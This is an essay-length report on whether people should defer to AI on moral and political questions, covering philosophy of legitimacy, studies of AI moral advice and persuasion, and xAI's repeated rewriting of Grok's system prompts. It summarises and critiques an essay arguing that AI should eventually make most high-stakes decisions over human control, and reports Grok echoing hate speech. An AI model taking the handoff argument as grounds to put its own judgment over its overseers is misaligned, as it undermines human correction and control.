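Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a machine could know better than Ruth whether the school wrongs the child, just as it could know better about the effects of repeating a year. But it might not. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett warn against assuming that a more intelligent system will be more moral.

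Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. A machine could still correct Ruth about what her own standards imply. If she thinks the school may teach a child to read in a way the child's parents dislike, the machine could ask why making the child repeat a year is different. But if it started from another society's standards, it could contradict her without either of them being wrong. She would need to know whose standards it was using before she could treat its denial as evidence against her view. If there are no moral truths even in this relative sense, the machine could only correct her factual beliefs and make her views more consistent. *Limitations of Computational Morality* criticizes proposals for artificial moral experts for assuming that moral expertise is possible without examining these questions.

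Disagreement among experts is a problem even for moral realists. Singh notes that moral philosophers remain divided over general theories and particular issues such as abortion, although one would expect experts to converge. If a yes-or-no moral question has a correct answer and philosophers split 60 to 40 on it, at most 60% of them are right, and a machine trained to agree with the average philosopher will do no better. A machine that did better would have to contradict many of them, and they would be poor judges of whether it had succeeded.

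Howell doubts that disagreement explains why moral deference seems odd. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet someone who had to take this on trust would seem worse off than someone who deferred about a controversial question. This point concerns the person who defers and doesn't resolve the difficulty of finding out whether the adviser is any good.

### Handing over the decisions

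*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (June 2026), a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. It recommends systems that think carefully about moral philosophy and revise their values as a result. It argues that such systems could be wiser and more virtuous than people, and quick enough for a period of very rapid change. It also argues that nearly all past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. According to the essay, having people stay in charge and take advice from AI would not be enough, because they would ignore the advice they most needed, for example about the suffering of wild animals or digital minds.

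The essay sets demanding conditions for any handoff. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should be good at philosophy, coherent, far more intelligent than people, willing to keep revising their values, and tested on less important decisions. They should pursue objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act on a compromise in which each moral theory gets votes in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection.

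Some of the argument's force comes from guesses about value. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that the world people would otherwise drift into would have less than a tenth of that. Human control would then achieve under 1% of the possible value. A machine with a one-in-fifty chance of reaching the best world, and otherwise producing nothing of value, would be a better bet. The essay's conditions rule out such a reckless gamble, but the example shows that, under these guesses, the comparison depends little on whether the machine is likely to be right. The example also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

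The harder problem is again McGrath's. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks to find out whether a system is good at philosophy. Philosophers can recognize a careful argument for a conclusion they reject, but careful philosophers hold incompatible views, so carefulness isn't enough to show that someone is right. The essay also compares human control over a wiser machine to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves. But we know Carlsen is better because he wins, and we have no list of moral questions with established answers to test a machine against.

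In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) objects to handing some decisions to a machine even if it decides correctly. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, she argues, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent who shares their vulnerability to take responsibility for the decision. In her view, leaving such a decision to a machine can be unjust even if human experts agree with the outcome. Bentham's Bulldog answers a related worry, that handing decisions to machines would disenfranchise people, by arguing that good decisions may matter more than who makes them and that the interests of vast numbers of future beings outweigh the loss. That doesn't answer Susienka's objection, which applies even when the machine's decision is good.

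Her argument limits the decisions a machine may make without settling what people may believe. A judge could accept a machine's view of what justice required and still take responsibility for the sentence, as long as she had done more than sign it. Similarly, Ruth could be persuaded by the machine and still owe the parents a meeting.

### How people rate a machine's moral advice

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models give moral advice as good as an expert's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults in the first study rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by other people. In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New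 York Times* column "The Ethicist". GPT-4o's advice scored higher than Appiah's on morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, and about the same on nuance. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

Other studies have had similar results. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that a team including Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School compared advice from GPT-4 and Appiah and found no significant difference in how useful people thought it was. The judges included ethics experts as well as students and people recruited online, which partly answers the cognitive scientist Gary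 Marcus's objection that crowd workers reading quickly might fail to appreciate an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time.

These results are good evidence that people find the advice sensible, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because raters can score moral advice only by their own moral opinions. An adviser who condemned slavery in a slave-owning society would have scored badly. Training models on people's ratings also makes high scores likely whether or not the advice is correct.

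Style matters too. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, and Dillion and colleagues thought this might explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result of Aharoni and colleagues to wording. The tone people prefer seems to vary with the stakes. In research described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people credited a warm chatbot with more moral feeling when a dilemma was minor, and a competent-sounding one when it was severe.

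Dillion's raters were not told that some of the advice came from AI, though they could often tell. People who know that advice comes from AI judge it less favorably. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies in which 2,604 participants in Britain read about fictional advisors, either human experts or AI systems, who gave identical advice. In the first study, 1,008 people each read two dilemmas. One involved killing someone as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. In the other, the death was a side effect of saving others, such as when someone diverts poison gas from a room of patients into a room with one person in it. The advisor either appealed to the greater good or said that killing is just wrong.

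Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them again, and blamed people more for following them. Even when they agreed with an AI advisor, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. They also distrusted utilitarian advice. Whether participants agreed with the advice explained part of this distrust, but after Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants still trusted the advisors who advised against killing more than those who recommended it, in both kinds of dilemma.

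The second study, with 1,030 people, compared two kinds of utilitarian advice: killing one person to save others, and helping strangers when that does more good than helping those close to you. In one example of the second kind, a character had to choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and spending it with her lonely, housebound mother. People again trusted the utilitarian advisors less. After the analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, the penalty remained only for advisors who recommended killing, even though more participants would themselves have chosen to kill the one person (45%) than to put strangers first (22%). The penalty was larger for human advisors than for AI, possibly because people expect machines to be utilitarian. Participants were more surprised when an AI advisor wasn't.

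This distrust is no better a guide to moral truth than Dillion's high ratings. If utilitarians are right, the participants marked down the advisors who gave the correct answer. The studies used invented advisors and short descriptions. Whether a real chatbot's advice changes anyone's moral judgment is a separate question. But a company that wants people to trust its model has a commercial reason to keep it from recommending unpopular sacrifices, whether or not they are right.

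## Who controls the machine, and whether that decides its legitimacy

When Ruth consults a machine, she also depends on the people who decide how it answers. On a political view of legitimacy, their role can matter more than the machine's accuracy. Even a very reliable source may lack the standing to settle contested questions for the public, especially if a few people control it.

### Why knowing best does not put you in charge

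In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher Estlund (2009) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that some people should rule because they know better. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Many people find that inference natural. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians breaks it into three claims: political questions have true answers, some citizens know those answers better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them more power. Estlund accepts the first two claims but thinks the third doesn't follow from them.

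Estlund's reason is that forcing people to obey requires a justification that a wide range of them could accept. He excludes crazy and vicious points of view, so a racist's objection to equality does not count. But reasonable people's objections count even when they are mistaken. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund argued that even if Catholics were right about what the laws should be, that would not make them legitimate bosses over everyone else. He thought the same of economists.

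Caplan found this close to circular as a defense of democracy. He thought "because I know best", if true, was a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us" (Cato Unbound, *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, 2006). Estlund agreed that majorities boss people too, but said that some bosses can be legitimate (Cato Unbound, *On Bosses*, 2006). His model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people of all views can see that they do. Critics object that some reasonable people reject democracy as well, so his test may leave nobody with authority.

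Suppose an education ministry gave Ruth's machine the final say over which pupils repeat a year. Its record of nine right answers in ten would be a good reason to consult it. But parents who reasonably doubted that record could ask who put the machine in charge, and being told that it is usually right would not fully answer them.

### Whether the objection applies to beliefs

Nobody is forcing Ruth to believe a chatbot, so Estlund's argument does not apply to her belief. He says each of us may form opinions about justice using whatever sources and methods we think best, whether or not other people would accept them. Ruth may therefore believe the machine even if every parent at her school distrusts it, but she may not impose its answer on them just because she believes it.

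This is a serious problem for anyone using Estlund to show that a privately controlled machine cannot be an authority over belief. The best response is that people can have great power over beliefs without using force. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) imagines Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science doesn't support this. She is free to change her mind, but AI can make it harder. Someone may use it to target her with propaganda. A personalized feed may show her only people who agree with her. Or a system may give her a statistical link between skin color and success, which she mistakes for evidence of causation. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts some products where shoppers will notice them first.

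Influence of this kind isn't always objectionable, since teachers and friends have it too. It becomes more troubling when people can't tell that someone is steering them, or can't easily go elsewhere. Whether either happens depends on how companies control what their models say.

### How a few people can change the answers

A company first chooses the text a model will learn from. It then trains the model further by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer. Many companies also write rules for the model's behavior and use them to decide which answers to reward. A company can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that is usually hidden from the user. Changing what a model has learned requires more training, but anyone with access to the system prompt can rewrite it in minutes.

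In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot on his social network X, in ways that shifted its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters recreated older versions of Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, then asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 instructions, Grok said it could not answer without neutral statistics. In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. With the July 6 instructions, which told it to be politically incorrect, Grok said the left was associated with more violent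 incidents.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk disliked that answer too. He promised a fix by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Musk's control over Grok was far from complete. FlowingData (2025) reports that by July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the test questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. That month, AFP found that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering, as it did when a user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In most cases, however, Grok didn't mention Musk, according to SpaceDaily,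 which carried the AFP story.

### What xAI said had happened

According to PolitiFact, users discovered in February 2025 that someone had altered Grok to keep it from naming Musk when asked who spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed both episodes on unauthorized changes. After the second, it began publishing its system prompts and said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that the change had violated its "internal policies and core values". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

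On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update the night before had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. In its statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI blamed instructions not to fear offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to be engaging. It said these had led Grok to echo hate speech already in the thread. If this is right, instructions to be blunt and engaging were enough to produce antisemitic answers, even if nobody at xAI wanted them.

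The Decoder instead links the episode to the new instruction to be politically incorrect. Willison, a programmer, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, possibly because the line was older than the published record. Either way, someone who had read every published prompt would not have known all the instructions Grok was following that night.

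### What control does to the evidence

Who controls the machine also affects what Ruth should believe, whatever she thinks about politics. A denial is evidence against her view only to the extent that the machine would have answered differently if she were right, so if its owner fixed the answer in advance, the denial gives her no reason to change her mind.

Suppose Ruth's machine is normally right nine times in ten, but there is a 20% chance that its owner has instructed it to reject repeating a year whatever the evidence. The chance of a denial is then 28% if she is right and 92% if she is wrong, so a denial should divide her odds by a little over three instead of nine. If she began at 70%, she should end at about 42%, not 21%. Even a 5% chance of such an instruction would lower the divisor from nine to about six. But if the only instruction she suspects is one to *endorse* repeating a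 year, a denial should still divide her odds by nine, because a machine following that instruction would not have denied it. By the same reasoning, an answer from Grok that Musk disliked was better evidence than one he had asked for.

Ruth has little reason to suspect anyone of rigging the machine's answer about repeating a school year. She would have more reason to suspect it on taxes, immigration or the company's own conduct, and the machine's record on education research doesn't show whether someone has interfered with its answers on those subjects.

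Musk could reply that he was correcting a bias, since other companies also decide how their models answer. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. It answered the same political questions much more neutrally, and its answers were similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant on X came from deliberate editorial choices, which seems right. But the version without the instructions may not have been neutral either, because all three models could share a bias from similar texts and feedback. The stronger complaint against Musk is that he promised to change particular answers because he disliked them.

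### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. That version is based on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

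In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. The company also promised never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise would forbid a rewrite like Musk's in July, but it doesn't cover bias that comes from training, or apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The default alone wouldn't stop a publisher from instructing a teaching app to favor the publisher's own methods, and Ruth might never see the instruction. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave developers broad latitude on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market", but users can't leave an app over a bias they haven't noticed.

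Objectivity is also hard to specify. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, described it as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text and that staff from several departments approve the result. It also takes public feedback. This process is much better than relying on one owner's complaints, but the company still has the final say.

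The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach. It says Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. But this reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. So Ruth's question about the effects of repeating a year would get a direct answer if the research were clear, while her question about parents' wishes would probably get several points of view.

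In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and used a Claude model to grade whether the two responses were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, though newer models have since replaced most of these. Grok scored this well a few months after July, which suggests that a high score guarantees little about a product whose instructions can change. The test also doesn't measure accuracy. If one side is right about a factual question, a model that argues equally well for both is even-handed but not very informative.

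*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* makes a related criticism of OpenAI's test of political bias. According to the article, OpenAI never defined bias and instead measured things like whether the model expressed personal opinions, amplified a user's emotional language or covered only one side of a topic. Those are sensible things to measure, but a model could do well on all of them and still be wrong about the facts.

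### Neutrality by government order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are neutral and nonpartisan and answer factual questions truthfully. The order's main example of partisanship was favoring diversity, equity and inclusion, which it called an ideological dogma. Companies could meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing any ideological judgments in their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on what agencies should request from vendors, including model documentation and a way for users to report bad outputs. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

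There is a reasonable case for rules like these. A government needs some way to choose its own tools, and an elected government, unlike Musk, answers to voters. The order also concerned government purchasing, so it didn't dictate citizens' beliefs or bar companies from selling other models to the public.

But an order that defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas as dogma is unlikely to seem neutral to that side. A later government could keep the wording and name different ideas. Governments also have an interest in a model's answers about their own policies. And if a company finds it cheaper to maintain one model than two, a rule for federal purchases could change the answers everyone gets.

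Even a neutrality rule that everyone accepted would not give Ruth a reason to believe the machine, any more than a ministry's command would. The order's disclosure requirement is more useful to her, because if she can read the system prompt, she can estimate how likely it is that someone has fixed the answer.

### When everyone asks the same machine

A machine that makes each person more accurate can still make a group less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will almost certainly be right. If they all adopt the answer of a machine that is right 90% of the time, each person does much better, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. Even if only some voters follow the machine, its mistakes will usually become the majority's mistakes once that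 share exceeds about a sixth.

This calculation overstates how accurate human majorities are, because it assumes that people's errors are independent. They never have been, since people went to similar schools and read the same newspapers. Estlund himself thinks there are "fatal obstacles" to applying Condorcet's jury theorem, the mathematical result behind the calculation, to democracy. If real majorities are right about some kind of question only 80% of the time, relying on a shared machine that is right 90% of the time would make them more accurate.

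Shared mistakes are also harder to discover. If every school followed the same wrong advice about repeating a year, there would soon be few pupils left whose results could show the mistake. This would be true even if teachers lost no skill by relying on the machine.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were three equally tempting wrong answers, independent models would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The similarity between unprompted Grok and its rivals is consistent with these findings.

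There is less evidence that people's own views are converging. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike. AI may have a similar effect on people's views, but they hold political convictions more firmly than story ideas. Sycophancy also works against convergence, since a model that agrees with each user will leave disagreements between users unchanged.

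Chatbots also differ, at least on some subjects. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chat systems scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" They collected the answers in November 2024, from models that companies have since replaced. The safeguards against endorsing a theory varied markedly with the chatbot and the theory. Companies seemed particularly careful about appearing racist and about national traumas such as 9/11. This is evidence against the fear that every chatbot gives the same answer. It also suggests that some of the variety reflects what each company fears being blamed for, which is not the kind of independence that makes a second opinion valuable.

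### Newspapers, competition and openness

Newspapers and encyclopedias have owners or editors too, and few people think this makes it wrong to believe them. Readers allow for a newspaper's politics, and Ruth could do the same for a chatbot. The comparison is fair, but a chatbot gives its answers in private and they may change from one day to the next, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so rivals can quote it and critics can look it up years later.

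Chatbots are in one respect easier to check than newspapers. The *New York Times* could give Grok its old instructions and see how it would have answered in May, but nobody can test how an editor would have covered the same story under a different owner. Rerunning chatbots this way could do a lot to expose interference if companies keep old models available and publish the instructions they actually use. Willison suggested that xAI automatically update its public record whenever it changed a prompt.

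Competition helps if people compare sources and stop using the bad ones. It helps less if they choose the chatbot that agrees with them, since a company can then profit from a slant its customers like. It would also do little for Ruth if her school bought one system for all its teachers.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that a society needs many human intermediaries who challenge one another, with AI as only one more voice among them. It opposes using AI as a central judge of misinformation. To know that such a system works, its designers would already need a reliable way to identify misleading claims, which is what they were trying to build. They could ask experts, but experts sometimes disagree, and their consensus changes. Designers can partly avoid this circularity by testing the system on claims that events have since settled. They can't do this for live disputes, where a central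 judge would have the most power, so the argument for keeping other voices is strongest there.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another protection. A company can't rewrite the instructions on a copy that someone else is running, so a track record Ruth compiled in May would still apply in July. Her copy would keep whatever biases it acquired in training, and if its maker fixed a mistake, she would have to download the new version.

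## What people do when an AI contradicts their convictions

Before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people respond when an authority contradicts their moral convictions. Their best-known case is *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the 2006 US Supreme Court decision that upheld Oregon's law allowing physician-assisted suicide. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measured opinion before and after the ruling. According to a summary on the research-funding website Grantome, they surveyed the same people more than once, using a nationally representative sample with extra respondents from Oregon.

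### Judging a court by its verdict

Skitka's group lets people say for themselves whether an issue is a moral one. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes asking people how closely their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, usually on a five-point scale. If two people oppose assisted suicide equally strongly, one because she thinks it is wrong and the other because he doubts that hospitals could run it safely, only the first has a moral conviction about it.

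Even before the ruling, people with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide had less trust in the Court to decide correctly, according to a survey of 727 Americans in *Gut Reactions* (Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka, 2009). People who were more religious trusted the Court more. Both effects were small. A one-standard-deviation difference in moral conviction went with a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation in trust.

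After the Court's ruling on assisted suicide, people who supported the practice on moral grounds saw the Court as more legitimate, and those who opposed it on moral grounds saw the Court as less legitimate. People with strong religious convictions about the issue also opposed the decision, but their view of the Court did not change. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Moral and religious convictions* that religious beliefs depend more on authority than moral beliefs do. If religious leaders announced that eating pork was now acceptable, many of their followers would probably accept it, but someone who thinks eating meat is morally wrong would not care what any authority said.

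The strength of people's moral convictions was also a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court was. A later study found the same pattern after the Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

These surveys can't prove that moral conviction caused the reactions, but experiments also suggest that it does. In one that Skitka and colleagues describe, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a questionnaire with a borrowed pen. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions. In another, people judged how a group had divided a donation to a charity with a position on abortion. Those with strong moral convictions about abortion thought the decision fair if they agreed with the charity, whether or not they had been given a say. In the first experiment of *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts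 Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), which had about 530 participants, people saw an authority as less legitimate when it punished something they found morally acceptable.

The damage may be superficial and temporary. Political scientists distinguish approval of a court's decisions from belief in its right to make them, and generally find that a single unwelcome ruling affects approval much more than belief in that right.

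If people treat AI systems as they treated the Court, someone with a moral conviction will think better of a machine that agrees with her and worse of one that doesn't, and the machine's earlier record will make little difference. The charity experiment suggests that publishing the machine's instructions or test results wouldn't change her opinion of it. The machine will probably have more influence over beliefs that she holds firmly but doesn't see as moral. Ruth's belief about the effects of repeating a year may be one of these, but her belief about parents' wishes is plainly moral.

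It can be rational to think less of a source that denies what you are sure of, as the earlier calculation showed. But that calculation also depends on how reliable you thought the source was beforehand, and people's earlier opinion of the Court had surprisingly little to do with how they reacted to its ruling. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the Court's decision settled the law whether or not anyone agreed, while a chatbot's answer has no effect on Ruth unless she believes it. And Skitka's group measured what people thought of the Court, not whether the ruling changed anyone's mind about assisted suicide.

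### Whether disagreement changes beliefs

Anyone who welcomes a machine's agreement but ignores its disagreement is making a mistake, because if agreement is evidence that they are right, disagreement must be evidence that they are wrong. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a belief, increases her odds by half whenever an adviser agrees, and ignores it whenever it disagrees. If the adviser is a coin, and five of ten tosses come up as agreement, she will end up about 95% sure.

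Responding only to an AI's agreement is a worse mistake when the AI is sycophantic, because its disagreement is more informative. Suppose Ruth is 70% confident in a belief, and a sycophantic AI agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence only to 76%, but its disagreement should lower it to 28%.

In an experiment on beliefs about economics, many people did change their minds after an AI disagreed with them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, surveyed Americans in December 2025 and January 2026 and selected 2,144 who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject. One was that tax cuts pay for themselves, and another was that when an immigrant takes a job there is one less for a US citizen. Participants first chose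 between the misconception and the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. After that they had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them without making up evidence. (OpenAI has since released much stronger models.)

Among participants who read no warning about the model, average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points. Of this group, 34.4% reversed their view, meaning they either stopped agreeing with the misconception or switched to the economists' side.

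Some of this change might have happened without ChatGPT. The researchers chose people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception, and people who give a strong answer once often give a weaker one the next time. Every group discussed its misconception with ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't measure this effect separately. It probably doesn't explain most of a 1.20-point fall within a few minutes. But because moderate agreement was enough to qualify, many of the participants who changed their minds may not have held the misconception as a conviction.

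People's opinions can be very unstable on questions they have not thought much about. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students talk with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. It disagreed with everything some students said, always agreed with others, and gave the rest one argument on each side. After at least five rounds, 59% of the students whose chatbot always disagreed had changed their stated position, including those who became unsure, compared with 31% of those who heard both sides and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed.

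Oddly, a third of the students moved away from a position after a chatbot had supported it for five rounds. Perhaps they became less sure as they thought about it, or perhaps they had picked a side because the chatbot asked them to. Either way, the effect of constant disagreement is closer to the 26-point difference between the two groups than to the full 59%. Each group had only 27 students, so even that difference could be due to chance, although the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant.

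### Whose side the machine seems to be on

DiGiuseppe and Robison designed their experiment mainly to find out what happens when people think the machine is politically biased. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another group read the same warning along with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans in this second group read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Adolf Hitler and had given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized their party. Each side also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

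The stronger warning reduced the average change in belief by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The weaker warning reduced the average change by 23%. A fourth group read that AI systems may be biased in some unspecified way, which made almost no difference. So people discounted ChatGPT when they thought it was biased against them in particular, but even then nearly three-quarters of its effect remained.

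Participants who read the stronger warning stayed engaged. They wrote more than the others and argued back more, based on comparisons of paired transcripts that DiGiuseppe and Robison made using a language model. Afterwards they rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, trusted AI chatbots slightly less, and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. The warning had similar effects on Republicans and Democrats, and the researchers found no sign that it worked better on strong partisans or on people who already distrusted AI.

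A source's possible bias is a reason to discount its answer only when the answer fits that bias. If ChatGPT is supposedly left-leaning, a Republican who supports rent control has no such reason to discount its answer that rent control doesn't work. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about bias still reduced persuasion after they accounted for whether a misconception fitted the person's party. People seem to have reacted to ChatGPT as an opponent more than they considered how its bias would affect the particular answer.

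Fact-checks by chatbots with politics opposed to the user's produced a different result. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 and told one to take a left-wing outlook and the other a right-wing one. Each could use only news sources from its own side, but also had to cite a fact-checking site where possible. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each headline, and then rated it again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose which one to use in the second. On average, trust changed as follows:

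| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

How politically distant a chatbot seemed mattered only when it correctly confirmed a headline that was good for the other side. For example, a conservative who was told that a headline flattering to Democrats was true would tend to raise her trust in the headline less if the chatbot seemed very liberal than if it seemed moderate. Political distance made no measurable difference to how far people lowered their trust in false headlines.

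More worryingly, when a chatbot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, but it still made people trust the headline more. The chatbots probably made most of their mistakes on confusing headlines, where people had less to go on, so these figures may exaggerate how easily an error on a clear question would mislead people.

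The chatbots' accuracy therefore mattered far more than their politics. Both were correct about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. If people responded as they did in the first experiment, a chatbot that called only 60% of true headlines true and the rest false would raise their average trust in true headlines by less than 0.2 points.

DiGiuseppe and Robison may have found a larger effect of bias because they told people about the bias directly, just before asking them to defend one of their own beliefs. In the study by He and colleagues, people had to infer each chatbot's politics from its sources and writing style. They also judged headlines the researchers had picked, and few participants probably had a personal stake in many of them.

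### When the machine contradicts someone else

An AI can also contradict a person you were relying on. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a study in which researchers led by Penn State University offered 135 American adults a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex discussed the stresses in each participant's life and recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking therapy. Participants could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

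When CareBot agreed with the doctor's recommendation, participants found it more credible. When CareBot disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. The reported damage was to their view of the doctor, not of the AI. These effects appeared only when Dr. Alex seemed human-like. CareBot's disagreement created the most uncertainty among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

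It is sensible for a patient with no view of her own to become less certain when two advisers disagree. Calling the doctor lazy makes less sense, because Dr. Alex did the same work and offered the same second opinion in both groups. Participants seem to have judged the doctor's effort by what the AI concluded, much as people judged the Court by its ruling. But they had only just met Dr. Alex, and patients might give more credit to a doctor they had known for years.

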